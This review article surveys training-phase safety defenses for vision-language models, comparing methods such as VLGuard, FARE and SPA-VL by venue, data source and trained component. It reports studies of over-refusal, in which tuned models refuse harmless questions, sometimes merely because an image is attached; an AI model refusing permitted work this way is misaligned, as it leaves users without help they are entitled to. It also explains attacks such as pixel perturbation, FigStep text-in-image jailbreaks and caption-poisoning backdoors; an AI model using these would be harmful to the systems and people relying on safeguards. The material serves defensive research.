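# Training-phase defenses for large vision-language models, compared by venue, data source and approach

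## How vision-language models are built and why images weaken their safety training

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that also accepts images. Research papers also call it a multimodal large language model (MLLM) or VLM. A user can upload a photograph, chart or scanned form and get a written answer to a question about it. Most LVLMs start from a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Adding image input tends to weaken those refusals. Training-phase defenses try to restore them by changing the model's weights, training data or structure before anyone uses it.

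### From image to answer

An LVLM has three parts. The vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the image. The projector is a much smaller network that maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model then takes the projected vectors and the user's question as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

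The usual worked example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from two existing networks. Its encoder is CLIP, and its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, still treats LLaVA as the minimal template. Suppose a user uploads a photo of people standing around a car with too many suitcases and asks what problem they face. CLIP converts the photo into a set of vectors Z. The projector, in the first LLaVA a single matrix W, converts these into

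H = W · Z,

where each vector in H has the same length as one of Vicuna's word vectors. Vicuna receives H alongside the question and predicts the answer. The image vectors sit in the sequence exactly where words would otherwise sit.

Training usually runs in two stages. The first aligns the projector. The LLaVA team took 595,000 images with captions, froze both CLIP and Vicuna, and adjusted only W, so as to minimize

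−log p(caption | H).

In other words, W changes until the frozen language model, given the projected image, finds the right caption likely. The second stage is instruction tuning. Here the team used 158,000 examples of instructions about images with suitable answers, and minimized

−log p(answer | H, instruction).

The second stage updated both W and Vicuna's weights, while CLIP stayed frozen. GPT-4 wrote the examples from captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture, without seeing the images. Many later models use a two-layer projector, and some teams also train the encoder in the second stage.

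Both losses reward the model for reproducing the text in the training examples, and neither includes a term for safety. If the examples rarely contain refusals, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

### Why an image can undo a refusal

Two different things go wrong, and experiments can pull them apart.

One explanation is that the language model learned to refuse from text alone, so image vectors fall outside the region that safety training covered. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* with 1,110 malicious requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the request did not depend on. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later version of LLaVA with about seven billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and 1.9% with the text alone. A blank image still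 produced a rate of 56.9%, so the picture's content hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced the picture with a written caption, the rate was only 5.5%.

They then looked at the hidden states, the vectors that the language model computes internally. Inputs with an image formed one cluster and text-only inputs another. This separation alone doesn't show that images weaken refusals, because a model could separate the two kinds of input and still refuse both. Stronger evidence came when the researchers estimated how far a meaningless image shifts the hidden states and corrected for that shift while the model ran. The unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, while scores on two tests of general ability each dropped by about two points. So the ability to refuse was still in the weights, and the image had kept the model from using it.

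In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) traced the gap between image and text vectors to the first training stage. In one LLaVA model, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. Across a handful of open models, those with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.71), and the gap was already present before instruction tuning. With so few models, the coefficient is a rough guide at best, though it is consistent with the results of their intervention to reduce the gap.

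Instruction tuning can also weaken the refusals themselves. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, put LLaMA-2-Chat, a model with extensive safety training, through LLaVA's two training stages. They first used automatic classifiers to remove unsafe text and images from the training data. Then they tested the model on harmful requests with no image attached, so image vectors could not be the cause of any unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and it reached 96.2% when images were included. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, likewise found that tuning on images weakens refusals and that cleaning the data only partly restores them.

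The converted model also refused fewer harmless questions, 19.6% compared with 68% before the conversion. This would make sense if training on many examples where every question gets an answer makes the model more likely to answer anything.

How much each problem matters depends on the model, and newer models behave differently from the LLaVA generation. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten recent open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Five of them refused more than 90% of openly harmful written requests regardless of the accompanying image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% with text alone and 98.1% with a harmful image. These rates are somewhat inflated because the test used requests that models mostly refuse in text form. The models' weak spot was instead harm conveyed only by the image. When the written request was a neutral "list the steps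 to perform this activity", refusal of harmful pictures ranged from 10% to 93% across the ten models. When the same harm appeared as words drawn in the image, refusal ranged from 62% to 100%.

Li and colleagues also searched the models for individual neurons that drive refusal. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 per model, and silencing them cut refusal of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. For harmful images, the same search found only zero to nine, and silencing them had little effect outside the data used to find them, so refusal in these models still depends mostly on the text.

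Adding a blank image to a harmful request still affects whether the request succeeds, but the direction of the effect now varies by model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white canvas to harmful requests. The share that succeeded rose by 33 percentage points on Pixtral-12B and by 39 on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, but fell on several commercial models. A defense that makes a model more likely to refuse any request with an image may therefore help one model but make another refuse harmless requests too often.

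### Four ways to attack an LVLM

An attacker can alter an image's pixels to make a model more likely to produce a target text, such as the opening of a harmful answer. The attacker uses the gradient of that text's likelihood to find which small pixel changes would raise it, applies them and repeats. The perturbation budget limits the change. At 4/255, no color value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by more than 4, which a person will rarely notice. Images suit this search better than text does because pixel values vary almost continuously and words do not. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. A case between these two matters a good deal in practice,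 because many LVLMs share a vision encoder such as CLIP. An attacker can craft an image against the public encoder and try it on a model whose other parts are secret. One such attack made Google's Bard misdescribe images 22% of the time.

An attacker can write a harmful request inside an image without using any mathematics. FigStep, the best-known version of this attack, draws a forbidden instruction as a picture of text, followed by an empty numbered list, and the accompanying message asks the model to fill in the items. The language model's safety training covered words that arrive as text, but the words in the picture reach it as image vectors. The LLaMA-2 conversion by Lee and colleagues complied with 97.6% of FigStep prompts.

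A third kind of attack splits a harmful request between the image and the text. For example, "What proportions should I mix these in?" is harmless with a photo of two tins of paint, but with a photo of bleach and ammonia it becomes a request for a toxic gas recipe. A filter that checked the text and the photo separately would flag neither. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats such combinations as a separate class of threat, which methods inherited from text-only or image-only systems tend to miss. Attackers can also combine this method with altered pixels by making an ordinary-looking image whose vectors resemble those of a forbidden object, then asking how to make "these things".

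The last threat arises during training, when an attacker who can slip examples into the data can teach the model to misbehave. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples tie the bad behavior to a trigger, such as a faint pattern in the image, and the model acts normally until the trigger appears. Poisoning can require very few examples. Ye and colleagues describe an attack called ImgTrojan, in which replacing the caption of one clean image with a malicious prompt was enough to break the model's refusals with a 50% success rate.

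### Defending before use or during use

A training-phase defense changes the model before anyone uses it. An inference-phase defense acts on each request without retraining the model. It may clean the image, add a warning to the prompt, adjust the hidden states or check the answer. The correction that reduced LLaVA's unsafe rate to 3.2% was an inference-phase defense.

Researchers disagree about whether training-phase or inference-phase defenses are more efficient, mainly because they weigh different factors. Ye and colleagues credit inference-phase defenses with lower computational overhead, since they require no retraining, and with quicker adaptation to new attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that these defenses add delay, depend on extra models and give results that vary between datasets. Both are right about the factors they consider. ECSO, for example, is an inference-phase defense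 that has the LVLM check every answer it generates. If an answer looks harmful, the LVLM also has to caption the image and answer again from text.

A training-phase defense adds almost no computation per request, provided it adds no new parts to the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of defenses for text-only models, calls this the main advantage of fine-tuning. Before deployment, however, someone has to collect or generate the safety data, pay for the training run and have access to the weights, and a new kind of attack may mean repeating the process. Training can also damage things that worked before, usually by making the model refuse too much. Training-phase and inference-phase defenses overlap a little. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, separates out methods that update the model's parameters while it is in use, which add both complexity and computation.

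### Three measures that belong together

The commonest measure of a defense is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. For N harmful requests with answers y₁ to y_N,

ASR = (1/N) · Σ 1[J(yᵢ) = unsafe].

J is the judge, usually another model, that labels each answer. The bracket equals 1 if the label is "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. A lower rate is better, although the rate for the same answers can vary with the judge.

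Attack success rate (ASR) has an obvious limitation. In a hypothetical example, three models each receive 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless questions and 100 questions that test image understanding.

| Invented model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (ASR) | Harmless questions refused | Image questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60% | 3% | 70% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
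| Useful defense | 6% | 8% | 69% |

The second model has a perfect ASR but is useless, as the second column of figures, over-refusal, shows. A common test for over-refusal is XSTest, whose harmless questions look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The third measure is general ability, which researchers test with ordinary benchmarks such as MMBench or ScienceQA. It is needed because a model that produces only nonsense after training gives neither harmful answers nor refusals, so a test of over-refusal can miss the failure.

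Real models come close to the second row. Lee and colleagues gave their converted LLaMA-2 a further round of safety fine-tuning, and its ASR on requests with images fell from 96.2% to 0.7%. The model then refused 73.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, but the original LLaMA-2-Chat had already refused 68% of them, so the fine-tuning mostly restored its earlier tendency to refuse harmless requests. The model's average over three ability benchmarks also dropped from about 64 to 42. Nearly all of that loss came from MME, where the score fell from 61 to 2, while the other two scores fell by three to five points.

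XSTest contains only text, which limits its use for judging an LVLM. When Zhang and colleagues sent harmless but sensitive-sounding questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it refused 12% of them as plain text and 63% with a blank image attached. The image made no difference on plainly neutral instructions. A test of over-refusal therefore needs borderline questions, both with and without an image.

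## The defenses side by side, with their venues and data sources

In February 2025, Ye and colleagues listed thirteen training-phase defenses in a table, with a venue and brief description for each. They sorted them into two classes. "Data-driven" defenses mainly contribute a dataset: VLSafe, VLGuard, LlavaGuard, SPA-VL and RADAR. "Strategy-driven" defenses mainly contribute a training method: FARE, SIU, SafeVLM, TextUnlearn, Sim-CLIP, Sim-CLIP+, BaThe and TGA.

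The list is still a sensible place to start, and several later papers compare their results with methods on it. But four of the eight methods marked as preprints have since appeared at conferences, two of the thirteen entries don't train the LVLM, and the list has no column for data sources.

### The original thirteen

The table below adds the data, its size and the part of the model that training changes. Four rows draw on the papers that introduced the methods: VLGuard (Zong and colleagues); *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024); RADAR (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*); and Sim-CLIP+ (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*). The other rows rely mostly on the survey by Ye and colleagues, and a dash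 marks a detail it leaves out. COCO and ImageNet are large public collections of photographs. HH-RLHF is a set of text conversations with a chatbot in which people marked the better of two answers.

| Method | Venue in the survey, and later | Images | Questions and answers | Size | Part trained | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | CVPR 2024 | COCO | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with people in the loop | 5,874 (4,764 training, 1,110 test) | Dataset for any LVLM | Examples of harmless answers |
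| VLGuard | ICML 2024 | Five existing sets of memes, ads, private photos and dangerous objects | GPT-4V | About 3,000 training pairs on 2,000 images; 1,000 test images | LVLM | Safety fine-tuning |
| LlavaGuard | Preprint; ICML 2025 | SMID photographs and web searches | Human ratings, model-written reasons | 5,466 | Separate guard model | Rates images against a written policy |
| SPA-VL | Preprint; CVPR 2025 | – | Answers from 12 LVLMs | 100,788 | LVLM | Preference data |
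| RADAR | Preprint; no later venue confirmed | COCO | HH-RLHF and two other text sets; answers from LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 | 4,000 | None | Data for a detector of altered images |
| FARE | ICML 2024 | Any images, without labels | None | – | Vision encoder | Adversarial training |
| SIU | NeurIPS 2024 | One image per concept | Four kinds of fine-tuning example | – | LVLM | Unlearning of a visual concept |
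| SafeVLM | Preprint; no later venue confirmed | – | – | – | Added modules, then the language model | Safety modules inside LLaVA |
| TextUnlearn | EMNLP 2024; in its Findings volume | None | Text only | – | Language model | Unlearning |
| Sim-CLIP | Preprint; IJCNN 2026 | Images without labels | None | – | Vision encoder | Adversarial training |
| Sim-CLIP+ | Preprint; no later venue confirmed | ImageNet | None | – | Vision encoder | Adversarial training, aimed at jailbreak images |
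| BaThe | Preprint; no later venue confirmed | – | Harmful instructions with refusals, and ordinary image questions | – | Learned prompt vectors | Ties harmful instructions to refusals |
| TGA | Preprint; ICLR 2025 | – | Captions and retrieved text | – | LVLM | Brings hidden states for images closer to those for captions |

The survey's text also wrongly credits SIU to Chakraborty and colleagues, who wrote the TextUnlearn paper. Its table cites a different paper for SIU, so the text is off by one reference number. In their 2026 survey of multimodal safety, Li and colleagues credit Chakraborty's team with textual unlearning only.

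Sim-CLIP and Sim-CLIP+ both use a Siamese architecture and a stop-gradient mechanism, though the short description of Sim-CLIP mentions only the first and that of Sim-CLIP+ only the second. Two copies of the encoder with shared weights process an original and an altered image, and the training holds one output fixed while it moves the other closer. The two papers differ mostly in their target. In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) showed that the encoder resisted altered images in general. In their later paper, they wanted to know whether it would also resist images built to break refusals.

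TGA is easy to confuse with TGA-ZSR, which Li and colleagues also list. TGA-ZSR is a separate method that uses text to correct the attention of an image classifier under attack.

### What a venue is evidence of

The four methods that moved from preprint to conference are SPA-VL, TGA, LlavaGuard and Sim-CLIP. The source for Sim-CLIP's move is the *Sim-CLIP* project page (2026), from the laboratory that developed the method. RADAR, SafeVLM, Sim-CLIP+ and BaThe may also have appeared at a venue by now. TextUnlearn came out in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume for papers that reviewers found sound but that were not accepted to the main conference.

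Acceptance at a conference means that a few reviewers read the paper and judged it sound and new enough to choose over competing submissions. Reviewers rarely rerun the code and almost never attack the defense, so a venue is decent evidence that the paper makes sense but weak evidence that the defense works. It is weaker still in a survey table, because the label depends heavily on when someone compiled the table. Sim-CLIP, for example, was a preprint in July 2024 and a conference paper in 2026. Review may have improved the paper, but the labels differ mostly because of the date.

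The same defense can also appear at several venues in different versions, so citing it by name alone can be ambiguous. Helff posted the LlavaGuard paper in June 2024 and revised it in January and June 2025. The team presented one version at a CVPR 2024 workshop and another at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, then published the full paper at ICML 2025. The models at the CVPR workshop had 7 and 13 billion parameters, while a later version describes models of 0.5 and 7 billion. Ye and colleagues report a dataset of 4,940 samples with 599 for testing, presumably from the first version, and the later count is 5,466 with 824 for testing. Schlarmann and colleagues published FARE at ICML 2024, and the same work also appeared at a workshop there.

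The venues listed in surveys are copied by hand and contain mistakes. For example, Ye and colleagues list CIDER, a filter that runs while the model is in use, as an EMNLP 2024 paper, while Li and colleagues list it as an EMNLP 2025 Findings paper.

### Two entries that leave the model unchanged

LlavaGuard is a family of models that take an image and a written policy and return a rating (safe or unsafe), a category such as weapons or self-harm, and a short reason. Helff and colleagues started from SMID, a public set of photographs that people had annotated for moral and social content. SMID has many images of violence and hate but almost no sexual content, so they added images from Google and Bing searches until every category had at least 100. People then labeled each image on a four-step scale from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". A model wrote the reasons, with the human label in its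 prompt to keep the two consistent.

The more original part concerns policies that differ from place to place. Cannabis is legal in some countries and illegal in others, so the same photograph may need different ratings. Helff and colleagues took images with an unsafe label, rewrote the policy to permit the category in question, and changed the correct rating to safe. The policy exception rate (PER) is the share of these changed cases that the guard gets right. They combine it with balanced accuracy (Acc), which gives safe and unsafe images equal weight:

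PES = 2 · PER · Acc / (PER + Acc).

This is a harmonic mean, so a low value on either measure pulls the score down more than it would in a plain average. For example, a hypothetical guard with an accuracy of 0.9 that mostly failed to respond to policy changes and had a PER of 0.3 would score 0.45, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

LlavaGuard does not alter an LVLM that answers users. Helff and colleagues use it to annotate datasets and check the output of image generators. It arguably still belongs in the table, because a developer could run it over a training set and delete what it flags. That would be a training-phase defense, though probably a modest one. Zong and colleagues got only a partial recovery from similar cleaning, but they found the harmful examples with a text classifier, so an image classifier might do somewhat better.

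RADAR is further from a training-phase defense, because it is a dataset that Huang and colleagues built to develop and test NEARSIDE, a detector for altered images. For each example, they took a COCO photograph and a harmful text and searched for pixel changes that made LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce that text. They then gave the model the original and the altered photograph with the same question, and kept the example only if two judge models both rated the answer to the original harmless and the answer to the altered version harmful. The dataset has four sets of 500 examples for each model, one for training and three for testing, or 4,000 examples in total.

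The detector itself is a single vector. For each input, let E be the hidden state of the last input token in the language model's final layer. Averaged over the n training examples, the difference between altered and original inputs is

D = (1/n) · Σ (E_altered − E_original).

A new input counts as an attack if its projection onto this direction, E · D/‖D‖, exceeds a threshold t. Huang and colleagues set t to the average projection of all the training inputs, which is halfway between the averages for altered and original inputs. Detection takes only one pass through the model, about 0.14 seconds on LLaVA. Accuracy was 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. These accuracy figures apply to attacks that worked, since the filter had already removed altered images that failed to produce a harmful answer.

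The LVLM's weights never change, and the detector runs on every request, so NEARSIDE is an inference-phase defense. Someone could still use RADAR for training by pairing each altered image with the harmless answer. But the example shows a problem with the "data-driven" class, which describes what a paper contributes without specifying what happens to the model. The boundary with "strategy-driven" is also unclear, because researchers have to train on SPA-VL by some method, usually preference optimization, and every strategy needs data.

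### Later entries

Work since early 2025 has leaned toward preference optimization, often combined with adversarial training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is related to preference optimization. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs the same question with two images, one of which makes it harmful. *MSR-Align* (2025) adds written reasoning to the safety examples, and *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) builds on the approach of FARE and Sim-CLIP with larger robust encoders. The remaining rows and their venues follow Li and colleagues.

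| Method | Venue | Data | Part trained | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF-V | Preprint; NeurIPS 2025 | Human feedback on answers about images | LVLM | Reinforcement learning |
| ContraSafe-VL | Preprint, 2026 | 53,101 questions with images, including 10,115 contrasting pairs | All weights | Preference optimization over answers and over images |
| MSR-Align | Preprint, 2025 | 1,000 examples in 20 risk categories | LVLM | Reasoning tied to written safety rules |
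| Robust-VLGuard | ICCV 2025 | Image–text pairs, some matched and some mismatched | LVLM | Safety fine-tuning, also against noisy images |
| Robust-LLaVA | Preprint, 2025 | Images | Vision encoder | Large encoders with adversarial training |
| AdPO | Preprint, 2025 | Preference pairs and altered images | Vision encoder | Adversarial training with DPO |
| Adversary-aware DPO | Findings of EMNLP 2025 | Preference pairs, with altered images and hidden states | LVLM and the reference model that DPO compares it with | Adversarial training with DPO |
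| ProEAT | Preprint, 2025 | Altered inputs | Projector and language model | Adversarial training |
| BYE | NeurIPS 2025 | The developer's own fine-tuning set | None directly | Removes suspected poisoned examples before training |

The NeurIPS entry for Safe RLHF-V comes from the reference list of Wu and colleagues, who cite volume 38 of the proceedings. Their own paper carries a 2027 copyright notice from AAAI, which runs a large AI conference. The notice suggests but doesn't confirm publication there. The paper reports safety results on eight benchmarks, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

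### Grouping by the part of the model that changes

Li and colleagues instead sort defenses into safety fine-tuning, preference-based optimization and methods that need no training. They divide fine-tuning into "modality-wise" methods, which change one component, and "cross-modal" methods, which adjust how image and text work together. FARE and TextUnlearn are modality-wise because FARE changes only the vision encoder and TextUnlearn changes only the language model. VLGuard, Robust-VLGuard, TGA and ProEAT are cross-modal.

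This is more informative than the split between data and strategy because it suggests what a defense cannot do. The encoder never processes the written request, so making it more robust may stop altered pixels from misleading the model, but it doesn't make the language model more likely to refuse a plainly harmful question paired with an ordinary photo. TextUnlearn may make the language model less likely to give harmful answers, but an altered image can still make it misdescribe what the image shows, which matters if the image is a medical scan.

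However, Li and colleagues don't apply the idea consistently. They divide preference methods by whether people or models supplied the feedback, so AdPO is in a different group from FARE, even though it trains the vision encoder against altered images much as FARE does. Some entries also look misplaced. They put UniGuard under fine-tuning, but it adds learned noise to the image and a suffix to the prompt while the model is in use, and Ye and colleagues count it as inference-phase. The preference methods include GuardReasoner-VL, which is a moderation model like LlavaGuard, and MHALO, which evaluates how well models detect hallucinations.

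The other limitation is that their table includes only five of the original thirteen methods: FARE, TextUnlearn, VLGuard, TGA and SPA-VL. For comparing two particular defenses, the "part trained" column above is probably a better guide than either survey's classes.

### Where the images and the words come from

Most of these datasets draw on earlier ones. The same collections appear in training sets, in tests and sometimes in both. *VLFeedback* (2024), a large preference dataset in which safety is only a small part, also takes its questions from earlier sets.

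| Source | Use in training or construction | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | VLSafe; the RADAR detector | VLSafe; RADAR; image captioning for Sim-CLIP+ |
| LLaVA instruction data | ContraSafe-VL; VLFeedback | – |
| HH-RLHF conversations | The RADAR detector; keywords and sample dialogues for ContraSafe-VL | RADAR |
| SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V | Images for ContraSafe-VL | Two of the eight safety tests for ContraSafe-VL |
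| 66 derogatory sentences | – | One RADAR test set; the VisualAdv attack on Sim-CLIP+ |
| RTVLM | Harmful requests for VLFeedback | A safety benchmark in its own right |

Researchers who checked whether test questions appeared in the training data found little overlap. Wu and colleagues found no image–question pair from the SPA-VL or Safe RLHF-V tests in their training data, though three SPA-VL test images appeared there, each with a different question. Zong and colleagues kept to the training and test splits of the five image sets they used. Huang and colleagues separated their data more strictly. They took training images from COCO's validation set and test images from its test set, and no harmful text appears in more than one of their four sets. Two of their three test sets also use text sources that are absent from training.

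RTVLM is a clearer problem because Ye and colleagues list it as a benchmark, yet VLFeedback includes requests from RTVLM's safety tasks, including the multimodal jailbreaks. A good score on those tasks shouldn't count in favor of a model trained on VLFeedback.

A training set and a test set can be built the same way even if they share no examples. Both halves of VLGuard use the same five image sources, the same harm categories and questions that GPT-4V wrote from a single prompt. A model that does well on the test half has learned to handle VLGuard's kind of request, which may or may not carry over to an attacker's. This is why Zong and colleagues also tested on the FigStep attack. An outside test like this deserves more weight than a score on a dataset's own test half, even if its result is less impressive.

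Models write much of the text, which creates a less visible overlap. GPT-3.5-Turbo helped write VLSafe, and GPT-4V wrote both questions and answers for VLGuard. For ContraSafe-VL, a large Qwen model wrote the questions, chose the images and planned how to edit them, and nine other LVLMs supplied the candidate answers. Any tendencies of these models, such as frequent use of one style of refusal, can pass to models trained on their text.

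The bigger risk comes when a model that shaped the training data also grades the result. In VLGuard's helpfulness test, GPT-4V compares the model's answers with answers that GPT-4V wrote earlier. A model fine-tuned on GPT-4V's writing might do well partly because its answers resemble GPT-4V's. Wu and colleagues used three models to vote on whether each training question was safe. One of them, SingGuard-8B, later judged every answer in their safety tests, and another, Gemma-4-31B, decided which answers counted as refusals. If SingGuard-8B consistently misses some kind of harm, the training data may contain that mistake and the tests would not reveal it. Using a judge that had no part in building the data would have been an easy precaution.

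To test whether the images matter, Wu and colleagues had a model rate the safety of questions from several datasets, first as text alone and then with the image. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, with 3 or below meaning unsafe.

| Questions | Text alone | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Safe RLHF-V | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| ContraSafe-VL, harmful image | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| ContraSafe-VL, harmless image | 3.8 | 4.3 |

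On average, the SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V questions already looked unsafe as text, and the image made them look very slightly safer. A model could learn to refuse many of them from the words alone and then pass a similar test without using the image. The ContraSafe-VL rows look much better, partly because Wu and colleagues had used models to discard any pair in which the image did not change the verdict.

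## Supervised fine-tuning on curated safety examples

Safety fine-tuning is the most direct way to restore an LVLM's refusals. Researchers collect harmful requests about images, write the answers the model should give, and train on them as in ordinary instruction tuning. It is the baseline for many later defenses. Researchers mostly agree on the method but disagree about what the examples have to contain.

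The loss has two parts:

L = L_safe + λ · L_general.

L_safe is the average of −log p(safe answer | image, request) over the safety examples, and L_general is the average of −log p(answer | image, question) over ordinary ones. A model could make L_safe very small by refusing everything. L_general penalizes this, because a model that refuses to answer "What color is the bus?" assigns low probability to the expected answer. λ sets the weight of this penalty.

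Researchers usually set λ indirectly, by mixing safety examples and ordinary examples in one dataset. If every example counts equally, λ is the number of ordinary examples divided by the number of safety examples. With 2,000 refusals and 6,000 ordinary answers, λ is 3.

### From VLSafe to VLGuard

The earlier attempt, VLSafe, came from DRESS (2024). According to the survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024), DRESS trained an LVLM on a language model's written critiques of its answers and suggestions for refining them. For harmlessness, DRESS used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write harmful requests to accompany COCO photographs, then filtered the results over several rounds with human involvement. COCO photographs mostly show everyday scenes, so the harmful content had to come from the text.

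Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to cover harm in images as well as text. Of its 2,000 training images, 900 came from Privacy Alert (Flickr photos labeled private or public), 500 from a set of hateful memes, 300 from a set of images of dangerous objects such as weapons, 200 from deceptive advertisements and 100 from political memes.

GPT-4V then processed each image with a single prompt, first classifying it as harmful or harmless. For a harmful image, it picked a category (privacy, risky behavior, deception or discrimination), wrote a question about the image, and wrote a 100-to-200-word refusal explaining the problem. For a harmless image, it wrote two questions, one ordinary and one that OpenAI's usage policy forbids answering, with a response to each. For a photo of a woman watching a musician, for example, it wrote a question about her facial expression and a request for personal details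 about the people shown.

The training set has 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images. (A table in the paper's appendix swaps the two figures, but every image has exactly one refusal, so there are 2,000 refusals either way.)

Pairing each harmless image with both a safe and an unsafe question teaches the model that the image alone doesn't determine whether it should answer. Harmful images never come with a question the model should answer, so a model could learn to refuse any question about a picture of a gun. The labels are also fairly noisy. One of the researchers judged 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's labels and agreed with them on 81.

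Mixed fine-tuning adds the VLGuard safety examples to the original instruction-tuning set. They make up about 0.3% of LLaVA-1.5's data, so the ratio of ordinary to safety examples (λ) is above 300. Post-hoc fine-tuning briefly trains a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples, for a λ of about 3. This took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs for the 7B model, so it is the practical choice for anyone who didn't train the original model.

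The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first four columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered, so lower is better. The suffix is an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

| Training | Harmful images | Harmful requests about harmless images | FigStep | Written requests with a suffix | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
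| Original model | 72.6% | 87.5% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 13.1% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 82.4% |

The two methods give nearly the same result despite a hundredfold difference in λ. This makes sense if the harmful requests are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, because L_safe and L_general would hardly conflict. Average accuracy on the image-question benchmarks ScienceQA and VizWiz rose from 61.4% to about 63%. When Zong and colleagues left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, accuracy held up, but the model answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding 5,000 text-only examples fixed this about as well as adding image questions.

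The refusals also extended to a type of harm missing from training. Zong and colleagues trained a model on 500 VLGuard images, none related to privacy, and it refused every privacy-related image in the test.

Stronger attacks succeeded more often. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its request succeeded 62% of the time on the original model, 34% after post-hoc fine-tuning and 20% after mixed fine-tuning. When image pixels were altered within a perturbation budget of 16/255, the mixed model produced toxic text in 41.5% of cases, compared with 39.0% for the original model under no attack. Safety fine-tuning leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so an attacker can still compute a gradient and use it to choose the pixel changes.

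### What cleaning the data achieves

A defense that requires fewer resources is to remove the training data that made the model less safe. Zong and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5's tuning data through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual role play and insults aimed at religious groups. They removed these and retrained the model.

Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 9.5% of XSTest's harmful questions before it was connected to images. LLaVA answered 26.5%, and the cleaned version answered 22.5%. On the 13B model, cleaning recovered most of the lost safety on XSTest (from 10.0% to 6.5%, against 5.5% for Vicuna) but less than half of it on requests with the suffix. Llama Guard surely missed some harmful examples, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The rest probably comes from the lack of refusals in the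 tuning data, which deleting examples can't fix.

### The cost on newer models

In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found that post-hoc fine-tuning on VLGuard lowered the score of one newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 62.9% to 45.8% on a benchmark with several images per question. That is a much larger loss than the "(almost) no cost" in the VLGuard paper's title suggests. InternVL2.5-8B lost only two points on the same test. Most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry", so the models were refusing rather than losing the ability to read images.

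Ding and colleagues tested what triggered the refusals by varying the image that accompanied harmless instructions. The tuned Qwen model refused 17.6% of them as plain text, 32.6% with a relevant image and 42.2% with a blank white one. So the model had partly learned to refuse because an image was present. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found a different shortcut, in which refusals depend on a question's opening word.

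Ding and colleagues report that ordinary examples make up 33% of VLGuard's training mix. That matches the share of harmless questions in the dataset itself, without the 5,000 extra examples. If they left those examples out, they tested the version that Zong and colleagues had already found to refuse too much. Ding and colleagues' results would then overstate the drawbacks of using VLGuard as its developers recommend.

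### When the question gives the harm away

VLGuard's near-zero rates leave open whether the model is using the image at all. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from the odd result that training on text alone seemed to protect LVLMs about as well as training on images and text. They suspected that the tests' written questions already described the harm, the same weakness that Wu and colleagues later measured in SPA-VL.

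They call this visual leakage. Let J be a judge, T the text and I the image. An unsafe pair leaks when

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe,

meaning that the judge reaches the same verdict without the image. In VLSafe, the judge rated 91.4% of pairs unsafe, and 91.1% were unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. In the other three datasets they checked, including the question set behind FigStep, the gap was also under one percentage point.

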